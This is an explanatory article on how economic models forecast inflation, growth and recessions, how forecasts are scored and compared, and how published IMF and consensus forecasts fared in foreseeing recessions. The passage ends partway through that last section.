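# Can economic models forecast inflation, booms and recessions?

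## What economic models are and what their forecasts claim

Macroeconomic forecasting means predicting how a whole economy, especially its inflation, output and unemployment, will develop over the coming months and years. Central banks use forecasts to set interest rates, governments to plan taxes and spending, and firms to decide on investment and pay. Most forecasters work with models, which are sets of equations or computer simulations that turn data on the economy so far into figures for the quarters ahead. The forecast horizon, or how far ahead a forecast extends, usually ranges from the current quarter to about three years.

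### Inflation, growth, recession and boom

Oner (2010), in *Back to Basics*, defines inflation as the rate at which prices rise over a given period. To measure it, statistical agencies choose a basket of goods and services that resembles what households buy. According to the Cleveland Fed's *Inflation Explained*, they multiply the quantity of each item by its current price and add up the results. If the basket cost £1,000 a year ago and costs £1,030 now, annual inflation is 3%. This is headline inflation, which covers every item in the basket. Core inflation filters out temporary swings in particular prices. Ball, Carvalho and colleagues trace the standard version, which leaves out food and energy, to a 1975 proposal by the economist Robert Gordon.

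Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces. Real GDP removes the effect of price changes, so its growth rate measures only changes in output. Agencies revise GDP for years as they get more information, so growth forecasters start from an uncertain estimate of the present. But official UK consumer price figures are not revised after they are first published, according to the Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026).

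Recession has several definitions, which do not always agree. International comparisons often count any calendar year in which real GDP fell. Newspapers favour two consecutive quarters of falling real GDP. *How Economists Define and Determine Recessions* calls this rule of thumb the Shiskin rule and treats it only as a warning sign. In the United States, a committee at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, decides when recessions begin and end. The NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* requires a marked fall in economic activity that is widespread and lasts more than a few months, and the committee looks at income, employment, spending, sales and industrial production as well as GDP. The collapse of 2020 counted even though it lasted only two months, because an extreme reading on one criterion can make up for a weak one on another. The recession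 of 2001 also counted, although GDP never fell for two quarters running. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles US GDP, explains such mismatches by the weight the committee gives to monthly indicators, especially employment.

The committee also announces peaks months after they occur. It announced in December 2008 that activity had peaked in December 2007, and its fastest announcement of a peak, in 2020, took four months. Forecasters may thus spend much of a recession without official word that it has begun. This is one reason they put effort into the nowcast, an estimate of the current quarter or month made before the official figure is out.

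Economists use "boom" more loosely than "expansion", to mean a period when growth is well above trend or output is above potential, the level an economy can sustain without rising inflation. Nobody can observe potential output directly, so a boom is easier to identify afterwards than at the time. No committee dates booms. The NBER classes every period outside a recession as an expansion and regards expansion as the economy's normal state.

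### The families of model

The simplest forecasts need no model. Using a naive rule, a forecaster might predict that next year's inflation will match last year's, or equal a constant such as the 2% that many central banks target.

An autoregression (AR) predicts a variable from its own past values. The most basic version needs two estimated numbers: the variable's average, and its persistence, the share of today's gap from the average that survives into the next period. The forecast for the next period is

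average + persistence × (current value − average).

Suppose that inflation averages 2%, that persistence is 0.7 from one year to the next, and that inflation now stands at 5%. The gap is 3 points. The forecasts are then

- next year: 2 + 0.7 × 3 = 4.1%
- the year after: 2 + 0.7 × 0.7 × 3 = 3.5%
- the third year: 2 + 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 3 = 3.0%

By the tenth year the forecast is down to 2.1%. Such a model always predicts a return to the average. Starting from 5% it never predicts 6%, and starting from 2% it predicts 2% at every horizon, so it cannot predict a surge that begins in calm conditions. An autoregression that uses several past values can predict a further rise before the decline, but its forecasts still return to the average as long as persistence stays below one. The two naive rules are extreme cases of autoregression, with persistence of zero giving the constant and persistence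 of one giving "the same as last year".

A vector autoregression (VAR) extends the idea to several variables, so that past growth and past interest rates can also help to predict inflation. A VAR has many coefficients to estimate. Edge and Gürkaynak, in *How Useful Are Estimated DSGE Model Forecasts for Central Bankers?*, used one with seven US series and four quarters of history for each. Each of its seven equations has 28 coefficients and a constant, which makes 203 numbers to estimate, while forty years of quarterly data provide only 160 observations of each series. With so many coefficients, the model fits random variation in the past data and forecasts badly. The Bayesian version (BVAR) reduces this problem by using priors, which are beliefs that the modeller states in advance. A common prior is that a variable's own recent values matter most and that the other coefficients are near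 zero, unless the data provide good evidence otherwise.

Nothing in a VAR explains why one variable should move another. A Phillips curve adds a piece of economic theory: inflation depends on expected inflation and on slack, the amount of idle capacity in the economy. In its plainest form,

inflation = expected inflation − slope × slack + shock,

where a shock is a change that the model does not explain, such as a war or a jump in energy prices. With expected inflation of 2%, output 1% below potential and a slope of 0.3 (a value chosen for illustration), the prediction is 1.7%. To use the curve, a forecaster first has to forecast slack and expectations, and slack is hard to pin down even in the present. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) of November put slack in the final quarter of the year at 1.0% of potential output; in July the Bank had projected 1.3%.

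A dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model contains the most theory of all. "Dynamic" means that it follows the economy through time, "stochastic" that random shocks hit the economy, and "general equilibrium" that the outcomes in all its markets must be consistent with one another. Its builders derive the economy's path by assuming that each household and firm chooses the best plan available to it.

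Agent-based models drop that last assumption. The modeller writes rules of behaviour for many different simulated households, firms and banks, lets them trade with one another, and adds up what they do. For example, a firm might raise its price whenever it sells out. Repeated runs with different random draws produce a spread of outcomes, and their average can serve as the forecast.

Many official forecasts come from people who consult several models and then use their own judgment. Staff at the US Federal Reserve prepared one of these judgmental forecasts, the Greenbook, eight times a year until 2010, when it became the Tealbook. Edge and Gürkaynak point out that such forecasters know much more than seven data series contain. They add that judgment also enters a DSGE model through its builders' choice of equations, so model forecasts and judgmental forecasts are less distinct than their names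 suggest.

### From a DSGE model to a forecast

*Decompositions, forecasts and scenarios from an estimated DSGE model* (Albuquerque, Chan and colleagues, 2025) documents the current version of COMPASS, the Bank of England's main DSGE model. Its construction shows how economists turn a theory of behaviour into a numerical forecast.

In COMPASS, about 83% of households plan ahead, saving and borrowing to spread their consumption over time; the rest spend whatever they earn. Firms consider future costs when they set prices, but only some can reset them freely in any quarter, and unions set wages under a similar restriction. The central bank follows a rule that raises its interest rate when inflation is above target or output is above potential. Because prices adjust slowly, the model has a Phillips curve, in which inflation depends on expected inflation, past inflation, firms' costs relative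 to their prices, and shocks. Economists derive these equations from people's goals, and not from past correlations alone, partly because they hope the equations will still hold when policy changes, which is the concern behind the Lucas critique.

The resulting equations are too complicated to solve exactly, so the modellers remove long-run growth and replace each equation with a straight-line approximation around the steady state, the position where the economy would settle if no more shocks arrived. Every variable is then measured as a deviation from that position. In the simplified model, a shock twice as large has exactly twice the effect. Albuquerque and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not capture non-linear effects well, and suggest this is one reason it understates the inflation of 2022.

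The team then needed values for the parameters, the fixed numbers in the equations. They set some directly, such as the 2% inflation target and a 5% share for energy in household spending. They estimated others from 19 quarterly series from 1987 to 2023, again using Bayesian methods. They started with a plausible range for each parameter and gave more weight to the values that fitted the data better. They also had to decide which average the economy returns to. UK GDP growth averaged 0.56% a quarter before the 2008 financial crisis and 0.38% after it. Such a lasting change in the averages or relations behind a model is called a structural break. With a single average for the whole period, the forecasts would have drifted back towards a growth rate that the economy no longer reached, so the team gave the two periods separate trends. They treated the output figures for 2020 and 2021 as missing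 because the pandemic had distorted them.

To produce a forecast, the modellers use a statistical filter to infer which shocks best account for the latest data. They then solve the equations forward quarter by quarter, assuming that these shocks fade at estimated rates and that no new ones arrive. In COMPASS, for example, the foreign price of energy follows the same kind of autoregression as the inflation example above, so a jump in that price fades by a fixed proportion each quarter. Theory determines how the jump affects wages, prices and spending along the way, but the forecast still ends with a return to normal, as it does in the autoregression. Statistical description also makes up more of these models than their name implies. In the well-known US model by Frank Smets and Raf Wouters that Edge and Gürkaynak tested, 17 of the 36 estimated parameters describe the behaviour of the shocks.

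Any estimated model, whatever its theory, depends on the years its data cover. For rich countries, many of those years fall in the Great Moderation, the period from the mid-1980s to 2007 when large swings in inflation and output were rare. Edge and Gürkaynak cite evidence that lasting movements in US inflation, which forecasters can hope to predict, shrank in this period, while temporary and unpredictable ones came to dominate. Data from these years also contain few deep recessions or inflation surges that modellers can use for estimation.

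### How the Bank of England assembles a forecast

The Bank of England publishes forecasts four times a year, each reaching twelve quarters beyond the quarter of publication. When its staff prepare a November report, their complete quarterly data end in June, so they first have to estimate the third quarter, which is over, and the fourth, which is under way. For these two quarters they rely on statistical models with little economic theory rather than on COMPASS, because such models tend to be more accurate at short horizons. One set extrapolates the detailed components of the consumer price index. Another combines official figures with business surveys to estimate GDP and the state of the labour market.

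COMPASS provides the framework from the following quarter onwards, with the near-term estimates as its fixed starting point. For inflation, the statistical models cover one more quarter. Staff attach further models to COMPASS because it does not produce every figure the Bank needs. One uses simple accounting and statistical relations to derive unemployment and other variables from COMPASS's output, another tracks how credit conditions affect different sectors, and a group of models informs the wage forecast. Lloyd, Moreira and Zacek (2026), in *The second Macro Modelling for Monetary Policy Forum*, describe several newer tools, including a model with many types of household that staff used in November 2025 to help build a scenario of weak demand. Speakers at that forum agreed that nobody should apply any of these models mechanically.

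Finally, staff and members of the Monetary Policy Committee (MPC), which sets the Bank's interest rate, use their judgment to adjust the figures for whatever they think the models miss. Until recently, the forecast represented the committee's "best collective judgement". It is now a weaker claim, a projection that a majority of members accept as a reasonable baseline.

The change followed a 2024 review of the Bank's forecasting by Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. One of his recommendations, reprinted in *The Bernanke Review into the Bank of England's forecast process*, was to replace COMPASS or at least revamp it thoroughly. The 2025 version has an energy sector, which the 2013 original lacked.

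### Points, ranges and conditions

A point forecast is a single number, such as inflation of 4.0% in a year's time. Hardly any forecasters expect it to be exactly right. A probability forecast assigns probabilities to a range of outcomes. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020) explain in *Forecasting* that its most common form is the forecast interval, which gives a range and the probability that the outcome will fall within it.

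The Bank of England draws its intervals as a fan chart, a band that gets wider further into the future. Outcomes should land inside the fan 90 times out of 100. In November 2026 staff set the fan's width from the Bank's forecast errors (outcome minus forecast) since 2004, leaving out those made during the pandemic. The stated odds hold only if future errors resemble past ones and nothing on the scale of the pandemic recurs. One outcome in ten should fall outside the fan, so a single miss proves little, and checking whether the odds were right takes a long run of forecasts.

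Most central bank forecasts are also conditional, meaning that they describe what would happen if certain variables followed assumed paths. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (Coroneo, 2025) identifies this conditionality as a key theme of the Bernanke review. The Bank of England takes its paths for interest rates, the exchange rate and wholesale energy prices from financial markets, and it assumes that the government will carry out its announced tax and spending plans. The November 2026 projections show how much forecasts depend on such assumptions. In the adverse scenario below, oil is about 30% more expensive than in the central projection and gas a little over 50% more expensive, and workers and firms respond with larger increases in wages and prices. The weaker demand scenario keeps the central projection's energy prices but assumes that households and firms cut their spending.

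| Fourth quarter of | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rate assumed in all three cases (%) | 3.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| Inflation, central projection (%) | 3.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Inflation, adverse scenario (%) | 4.0 | 5.5 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Inflation, weaker demand scenario (%) | 3.8 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

In July the central projection for the end of 2027 was 2.1%. It almost doubled in four months, mainly because conflict in the Middle East pushed up the energy prices that the Bank feeds into its models. A forecast can therefore miss because of the model or because of the inputs its users supplied, and learning from the miss requires separating the two.

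The interest rate path causes a further difficulty. In *Central reservations* (2026), Alan Taylor, a member of the MPC, calls conditional forecasts "what-if" exercises and notes that the market path has predicted actual interest rates very poorly over the past twenty years. Part of the reason is that market rates include a risk premium on top of what investors expect. Taylor argues that in recent forecasts this made assumed policy so tight that COMPASS alone would have forecast inflation below 2%. The published forecasts still ended near 2%, which made sense only if unexplained boosts to demand kept arriving throughout the forecast, and they never came. On this account, the published number was partly a by-product of its assumptions, and was not what the model would have produced, or the committee would have chosen, as a plain prediction.

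Forecasters sometimes choose not to give a central forecast. In April 2026, with the Middle East conflict unsettling energy markets, the MPC published three scenarios instead. The only recent precedent was May 2020, when it published a single "illustrative scenario" for the pandemic.

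## How forecasts are scored and models compared on past data

To compare models, economists pick a past date, work out what each model would have forecast then, and check those forecasts against what happened. This is an out-of-sample test, because the data used to score a model were not used to estimate it.

### Running the contest

Abiry, Hurley and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from forecast errors*, describe how Bank of England staff run such a contest:

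1. Choose a starting date, in their case early 2015, and estimate each model on the data available then.
2. Forecast the current quarter and the next twelve.
3. Move the date forward by one quarter, add the new data, estimate the models again and make new forecasts.
4. After the last date, collect the errors and summarise them separately for each horizon.

By the end of 2025 they could score 43 forecasts of current-quarter inflation but only 31 forecasts of inflation twelve quarters ahead, because the outcomes for the later ones were not yet known. Estimating a model repeatedly can be slow. Edge and Gürkaynak took about two months to estimate their DSGE model more than 300 times.

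In this procedure the estimation sample keeps growing. Some modellers instead drop the oldest quarter whenever they add a new one. Their models adapt faster after a structural break, but each estimate uses fewer observations.

Forecasts also need to use the same information to be compared fairly. Bank of England staff ran COMPASS, their DSGE model, with and without the paths for interest rates, energy prices and other variables assumed in the official forecast. Without these paths, the model's typical error for current-quarter inflation was about three times that of the official forecast. With them, the two errors were equal.

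### Real-time data and revisions

Real-time data are the figures as they stood on the day of the forecast. Using them requires an archive of old releases, which economists call vintages. Croushore and Stark (2001) built such an archive for the United States in *A real-time data set for macroeconomists*, using quarterly snapshots of the main series.

Revisions have changed the record of Britain's recessions. In June 2013, statisticians raised their estimate of growth in the first quarter of 2012 by 0.1 percentage points, to exactly zero (Hern 2013, *Britain never had a double dip recession*). This removed a recession from the record, because output no longer fell for two quarters running. The same release deepened the 2009 contraction from 4% to 5.2%. *Rewriting history*, by the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which produces the UK government's official forecasts, reports that the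 first estimate for 2012 as a whole showed no growth, while later data put it at 1.4%. Revisions can go on for decades. The OBR's *Rewriting recent history* shows that the recession of 1990–92 is shallower, and the recovery faster, in newer figures than in older ones.

Data revisions can change which forecast looks more accurate. Suppose one forecaster had predicted growth of 0.5% for 2012 and another had predicted 1.5%. The first forecaster was closer to the initial estimate of zero, missing by 0.5 points rather than 1.5. But the second was closer to the later figure of 1.4%, missing by only 0.1 points rather than 0.9. Christopher Sims, in a published comment on Edge and Gürkaynak, says data revisions are about as large as forecast errors.

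The evaluator therefore has to choose which figure counts as the outcome. Abiry and colleagues use the one published about three years after the first release. By then statisticians have reconciled their separate estimates of production, income and spending at least twice, although they may also have changed their definitions since the forecast. The choice affects how accurate the Bank's forecasts appear. Measured against first releases, the four-quarter average of its errors for current-quarter growth exceeded one percentage point only during the pandemic. Measured against the later figures, the average exceeded one point in several periods, including the years after the 2008 financial crisis.

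Revisions also affect estimation. The latest data set mixes old figures, which statisticians have revised many times, with recent ones they have barely revised. Modellers usually ignore the difference. According to *Data revisions and real-time forecasting*, this can make both the forecasts and their stated uncertainty less accurate, and the best remedy depends partly on whether the goal is to predict an early release or the final figure.

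### Measures of error

The most common measure is the root mean squared error (RMSE). With n forecasts,

RMSE = √(sum of squared errors ÷ n).

The root mean squared error (RMSE) gives large misses extra weight because it squares the errors. The mean absolute error averages the sizes of the errors without squaring them, so a single large miss affects it less. To compare two forecasts, evaluators often divide one RMSE by the other to get the relative RMSE. A value below one favours the forecast whose RMSE is in the numerator.

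Suppose inflation over four years is 2%, 3%, 5% and 4%. A model forecasting one year ahead predicts 2%, 2%, 3% and 5%, and a naive rule always predicts 2%.

| Year | Outcome | Model | Constant | Squared error, model | Squared error, constant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
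| Average | 3.5 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 2 |

The RMSEs are the square roots of 1.5 and 3.5, or 1.22 for the model and 1.87 for the constant. Their ratio, the relative RMSE, is 0.65, so the model's typical error is about a third smaller than the constant's.

### Regressing outcomes on forecasts

A low relative RMSE shows only that the competitor did worse. To judge a forecast on its own, economists fit a straight line through the pairs of forecasts and outcomes:

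outcome = intercept + slope × forecast + error.

A good forecast has an intercept of 0, a slope of 1 and a high R-squared, which is the share of the variation in outcomes that the line accounts for. A slope below 1 means the forecasts vary too much, and shrinking them towards the average would make them more accurate.

For the model in the table, the intercept is 2, the slope 0.5 and the R-squared 0.30. These results look mediocre, although the model comfortably beat the constant. Adjusting the forecasts with the intercept and slope would have cut the RMSE from 1.22 to 0.94, but nobody could have known those values in advance. Edge and Gürkaynak therefore regard R-squared as a more charitable measure than RMSE. The slope is also very uncertain because there are only four observations. Its standard error is 0.54, so the true slope could well be 1.

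Abiry and colleagues use several related tests. The simplest is for bias, and checks whether the average error differs from zero. Others look at how a forecast for a given quarter changes as that quarter approaches. A forecaster who reacts fully to news as it arrives leaves no pattern in the revisions, so earlier revisions should not help to predict later ones. Nor should they predict the error:

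error = intercept + slope × latest revision.

A positive slope here means the forecaster revised too little, and a negative slope means the forecaster revised too much. Another test checks whether the errors for one variable are related to the forecasts of another. If inflation regularly exceeds the Bank's forecast when the Bank has predicted strong growth, its forecasts probably understate the effect of growth on inflation.

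### Telling skill from luck

In the worked example, the model's whole advantage comes from two years. The Diebold-Mariano test, which Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995, compares the average difference in squared error with how much that difference varies:

statistic = average difference ÷ (standard deviation of the differences ÷ √n).

The differences are 0, 0, 5 and 3. Their average is 2 and their standard deviation is 2.45, so the statistic is 2 ÷ (2.45 ÷ 2), or about 1.6. With four observations, it would have to exceed 3.18 to be significant at the usual 5% level. If the two methods were equally accurate on average, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in five, so these four observations don't establish that either method is more accurate. If the next four years gave the same results, the statistic would rise to 2.5, just above the threshold of 2.36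 for eight observations.

This simple version assumes that the differences are unrelated from one period to the next. *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts* (2022) includes it among several variants as a baseline that shows the effect of ignoring autocorrelation, the tendency of neighbouring values to resemble each other. With longer horizons the assumption fails. If a forecaster looks four quarters ahead every quarter, one energy shock spoils several forecasts in a row, and forty errors may contain little more information than ten independent ones. The usual remedy is to replace the variance of the differences with

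variance + 2 × (sum of the autocovariances up to lag h − 1),

where h is the number of periods ahead and an autocovariance measures how strongly the differences move with their own earlier values. Small samples call for another adjustment. Many contests, such as the comparison of models for Canada in *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026), use one that David Harvey, Stephen Leybourne and Paul Newbold proposed in 1997. It multiplies the statistic by

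√[(n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n) ÷ n].

For 31 forecasts that look twelve quarters ahead, this factor is 0.63, which reduces the test statistic by more than a third. The calculation can still fail, because the estimated variance can be negative, which is impossible for a true variance. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, found that this happens often in samples of realistic size. When it does, Bank of England staff switch to an estimator that cannot go below zero.

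Failing to reject equal accuracy does not prove that two forecasts are equally good. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026) compares neural networks with a no-change rule for the US stock market on 966 trading days. The rule had slightly smaller errors, but the difference was not statistically significant, which the paper rightly attributes to a lack of statistical power. *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (2024) explains that a naive rule's errors can drift so slowly that the differences between its errors and another forecast's become highly autocorrelated. The test may then fail to reject equal accuracy even when the naive rule is worse.

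Researchers who try many models often make the opposite mistake of accepting a worthless model that passed by luck. If twenty worthless models each have a 5% chance of passing by luck, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Petropoulos and colleagues describe tests by Halbert White and Peter Hansen that address this by judging the whole set of models together. They also note that Diebold and Mariano designed their test to compare forecasts, whatever their origin, and that researchers later began using it to rank models.

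An average over many years can also hide a change partway through. The Bank's forecasts of wage growth were too high before the pandemic and too low after it, so the errors partly cancel over the full period. Abiry and colleagues therefore repeat their tests on a moving window of 16 quarters, with a stricter threshold because so many repetitions would otherwise produce false positives. This method is called a fluctuation test.

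### Whether a second forecast adds anything

A forecast that loses the contest may still be useful if its errors tend to offset the winner's. To find out, economists look for the best mixture of the two:

outcome = weight × forecast A + (1 − weight) × forecast B + error.

If the best weight on A is 1, B adds nothing, and A "encompasses" B. In the worked example, the best mixture puts 0.9 on the model and 0.1 on the constant, and lowers the RMSE only from 1.22 to 1.21, so the model comes close to encompassing the constant. Petropoulos and colleagues note that encompassing tests need a few more assumptions than Diebold-Mariano tests but may be preferable in some settings. Encompassing tests suit a central bank that already has a judgmental forecast and wants to know whether a model would improve it.

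### Scoring probabilities

A fan chart needs a score that takes its width into account. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, set out the two most popular ones. Lower is better for both. The logarithmic score is

log score = −log(probability density that the forecast gave to the outcome).

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the whole forecast distribution with the outcome. For every possible threshold, the evaluator takes the forecast probability that the outcome will not exceed it, subtracts 1 if the outcome did not exceed it and 0 if it did, and squares the result. The score adds these squares up over all thresholds:

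CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

where F(z) is the forecast probability of an outcome no higher than z, y is the outcome, and the term in curly brackets equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For a single-number forecast the CRPS is simply the absolute error, so it can put point forecasts and fan charts on the same scale.

Two bell-shaped forecasts of inflation can both be centred on 2% but differ in width, with standard deviations of 1 and 2 percentage points.

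| | Log score, outcome 2% | Log score, outcome 5% | CRPS, outcome 2% | CRPS, outcome 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow forecast | 0.92 | 5.42 | 0.23 | 2.44 |
| Wide forecast | 1.61 | 2.74 | 0.47 | 1.99 |

The narrow forecast does better in calm conditions and worse in a surge. Under the log score, a single outcome of 5% cancels its gains from almost four outcomes of 2%, compared with about two under the CRPS. The log score therefore penalizes overconfidence more heavily. Both scores are proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe.

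Calibration is a separate check on whether the stated odds were right. The evaluator notes where each outcome fell in its forecast distribution. If the forecasts are well calibrated, a tenth of outcomes fall in the lowest tenth of the distribution, a tenth in the next, and so on. With 20 independent forecasts, a test at the 5% level can reject a 90% fan like the Bank of England's only if at least five outcomes fall outside it. If the fan actually covered only 80% of outcomes, that would happen just 37% of the time.

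A useful forecast is also as narrow as it can be while staying well calibrated. A forecaster who issued the economy's long-run distribution every quarter would be perfectly calibrated but would never warn that a recession or high inflation had become more likely.

### Scoring recession calls

For a yes-or-no event such as a recession, the simplest score is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, counted as 1 for a recession and 0 for none. Users often want an alarm instead, and have to choose the probability at which it goes off. Its record is then summarized by the hit rate, the share of recession quarters in which it went off, and the false alarm rate, the share of other quarters in which it went off.

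In a hypothetical sample of 40 quarters, four are in recession. An alarm that goes off when the estimated probability of recession exceeds 50% catches two of the four and also goes off in two of the 36 normal quarters. Lowering the threshold to 20% catches three recession quarters but adds seven false alarms. The alarm then goes off in nine of the 36 normal quarters, a false alarm rate of 25%, but nine of its twelve alarms are false because normal quarters are much more common. The share of correct calls is a poor guide to forecasting skill, since a forecaster who never predicts a recession would be right in 90% of quarters.

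The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every possible alarm setting. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen recession quarter had a higher forecast probability than a randomly chosen normal one. The area is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. If a model gave two recession quarters 60% and 30%, and four normal quarters 40%, 20%, 10% and 5%, the recession quarter would rank higher in seven of the eight pairs, and the area would be 0.88. Halving all six probabilities would leave the area unchanged, because it measures how well a model ranks quarters by risk, not whether its probabilities are right.

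### Comparison by fit to history

Many macroeconomists have judged their models without forecasting anything. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott introduced the best-known approach, calibration, in 1982. (The calibration of a fan chart is unrelated.) They took most parameter values from outside evidence, such as long-run averages, and simulated an economy driven by random changes in productivity. They then compared its moments (statistics such as standard deviations and correlations) with those of US data. For example, they checked whether investment varied more than output in the model, and consumption less, as they do in reality.

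Matching moments tests whether a model produces fluctuations of the right size and pattern, but not whether it gets their timing right. In the worked example, suppose a simulation produced inflation of 5, 4, 2 and 3 in place of 2, 3, 5 and 4. The simulated series is the real one flipped around its average, so it has the same average, standard deviation and persistence. As a forecast it has an RMSE of 2.24, worse than always predicting 2. This may not matter to someone who wants to understand why economies fluctuate, since the simulated shocks were never meant to be the historical ones. But matching the moments is no evidence that a model can forecast.

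The Bayesian marginal likelihood is closer to a forecasting score. It is the probability density that a model gave to the observed data before its parameters were fitted to them, averaged over all the parameter values that the prior allows. For example, one model might spread its probability evenly over inflation rates from 1% to 3%, and another from 0% to 10%. If inflation turns out at 2%, the marginal likelihood is five times as high for the first model, because its probability is spread over a narrower range. If inflation turns out at 5%, the first model is ruled out. The measure therefore penalises flexibility that does not help explain the data.

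The log of the marginal likelihood also equals the sum of the log densities of the model's one-period-ahead forecasts, each conditional on the data up to that point, so it amounts to a log score with the sign reversed. But it covers all the model's variables jointly, including ones the user may not care about, and a model that does well one quarter ahead can do badly two years ahead. Researchers also usually compute it on revised data. It depends heavily on the priors as well. Smets and Wouters reported that their DSGE model fitted the data better than a BVAR, but Sims calls this result fragile because they left the settings of the BVAR's prior at default values without checking that these suited their data.

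### Traps in comparing models

The United States had four recessions between 1985 and 2020. If a warning signal went off before three of them, its estimated hit rate is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 99%. Using monthly data does not narrow this interval much, because the months of one recession are not separate events.

Judging forecasters only on how they did in the few crises can favour those who always make extreme forecasts. Lerch and colleagues showed this by simulating 10,000 outcomes that were only partly predictable. They compared an ideal forecaster, who used all the available information, with an "extremist" who added 2.5 to every ideal forecast. Over all outcomes, the ideal forecaster's mean squared error was 0.67 and the extremist's was 6.96. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist did better, with an error of 1.61 against 2.12. Permanent pessimists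 benefit in the same way when newspapers look back for people who predicted a crash. The effect disappears when outcomes are highly predictable, but few people think recessions are.

Lerch and colleagues found the same thing with real data when they scored four models of US growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. An autoregression whose coefficients and error size could drift over time was the most accurate overall, but a plain autoregression was the most accurate when they kept only the roughly one-tenth of quarters with the weakest growth. For the quarters with the highest inflation, all four models even seemed to predict the current quarter less accurately than a quarter a year away.

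The remedy is to score forecasts for every period. An evaluator who cares most about extremes can use a version of the CRPS that gives more weight to thresholds in that region. This works poorly when the test period contains no extreme outcomes, such as a run of calm years without a bust, because the models that gave extremes the lowest probability then score best in that region.

A weak benchmark can make almost any model look good. The model in the worked example beat a constant forecast of 2, but if inflation was 2% in the year before the test, repeating the previous year's inflation would have given the same forecasts of 2, 2, 3 and 5, and so the same RMSE. A benchmark can also be unfairly strong. A constant forecast of 3.5, the average of the four outcomes, has an RMSE of 1.12, better than the model's 1.22, but nobody could have known that average beforehand. Edge and Gürkaynak used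 a constant of this kind as one of their benchmarks, and Sims objected to it for this reason.

Hindsight can also enter through a model's design. Ricardo Reis, another commentator on Edge and Gürkaynak, points out that they used only 1992 data to estimate the parameters for their 1992 forecasts, but took the equations from Smets and Wouters, who published them in 2007. Economists had spent the years in between adjusting such equations to fit the data. Edge and Gürkaynak accept that a test is not truly out of sample if it covers the period a model was built to explain. The Bank of England's contest has the same weakness. The version of COMPASS that its staff tested on 2015 to 2025 includes a treatment of energy that they improved after the price rises of 2022, which may account for some of its small advantage over the official inflation forecasts two and three years ahead. Forecasts that people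 published at the time avoid this problem, but language models have it in a more direct form, since their training text may contain the outcomes themselves.

Finally, a model can forecast better than its rivals and still forecast badly. The DSGE model that Edge and Gürkaynak tested had a lower RMSE than the Federal Reserve staff's forecasts at most horizons, but beyond the current quarter its inflation forecasts had an R-squared of about zero. Edge and Gürkaynak called all the forecasts they compared poor. Sims replied that a forecast is poor only if some feasible alternative would have been better, and that it helps policymakers to know how uncertain the future is. Sims is right that a low R-squared cannot show whether the model was bad or there was little in the economy that could be predicted. Edge and Gürkaynak suggest that later research could find out by simulating data from the model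 and testing how well anyone could forecast those data.

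## The record of published forecasts on recessions and booms

Published forecasts are free of the hindsight that can enter comparisons between models. An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, examined such forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. They defined a recession as a calendar year in which real GDP fell, which gave 153 recessions in 1,306 country-years, or 12% of the total. The private-sector forecasts came from Consensus Economics, which surveys economic analysts and publishes their average forecast, known as the consensus. The official forecasts came from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which issues new figures every April and October.

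### Recessions in 63 countries

The table shows how often each source forecast a fall in output in the 153 recession years and in the other 1,153 years. The errors are averages over the recession years, in percentage points of growth.

| Date of forecast | April, year before | October, year before | April, same year | October, same year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus: recessions foreseen | 5 | 14 | 84 | 118 |
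| Consensus: false alarms | 8 | 18 | 27 | 33 |
| Consensus: average error | −5.85 | −4.82 | −2.01 | −0.41 |
| IMF: recessions foreseen | 6 | 17 | 81 | 113 |
| IMF: false alarms | 14 | 11 | 24 | 27 |
| IMF: average error | −5.85 | −5.15 | −1.94 | −0.52 |

In April of the year before a recession, the consensus forecast predicted 3% of recessions. That share rose to 55% a year later and 77% by October of the recession year. Early forecasts typically put growth at about 3%, and the economy then shrank by 2% or 3%. In January 2008, the consensus for US growth in 2009 was about 3%, and output fell by 2.8%. Forecasts made in April of the year before a recession missed by an average of 7.35 percentage points in emerging economies and 4.68 in advanced ones.

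False alarms were rare, but the early ones were far off. In the eight cases where the April consensus wrongly predicted a recession for the following year, growth was on average 3.4 percentage points higher than forecast.

The IMF did no better than the private sector, and the correlation between their forecast errors exceeds 0.9. For forecasts made in October of the year before, the private-sector consensus was more accurate in 47 countries and the IMF in 16, but Diebold-Mariano tests by An and colleagues found a significant difference in only 17 of the 63. The IMF's record looks worse in a wider count by Andrew Brigden of Fathom Consulting. BNN Bloomberg (2019) reports that he found 469 downturns since 1988, of which the IMF had predicted four by the spring of the preceding year and 111 by the spring of the year itself. The hit rate for the later forecasts was 24%, compared with 53% in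 the 63 countries. The wider count probably includes many poorer countries, where growth is more erratic and data arrive later.

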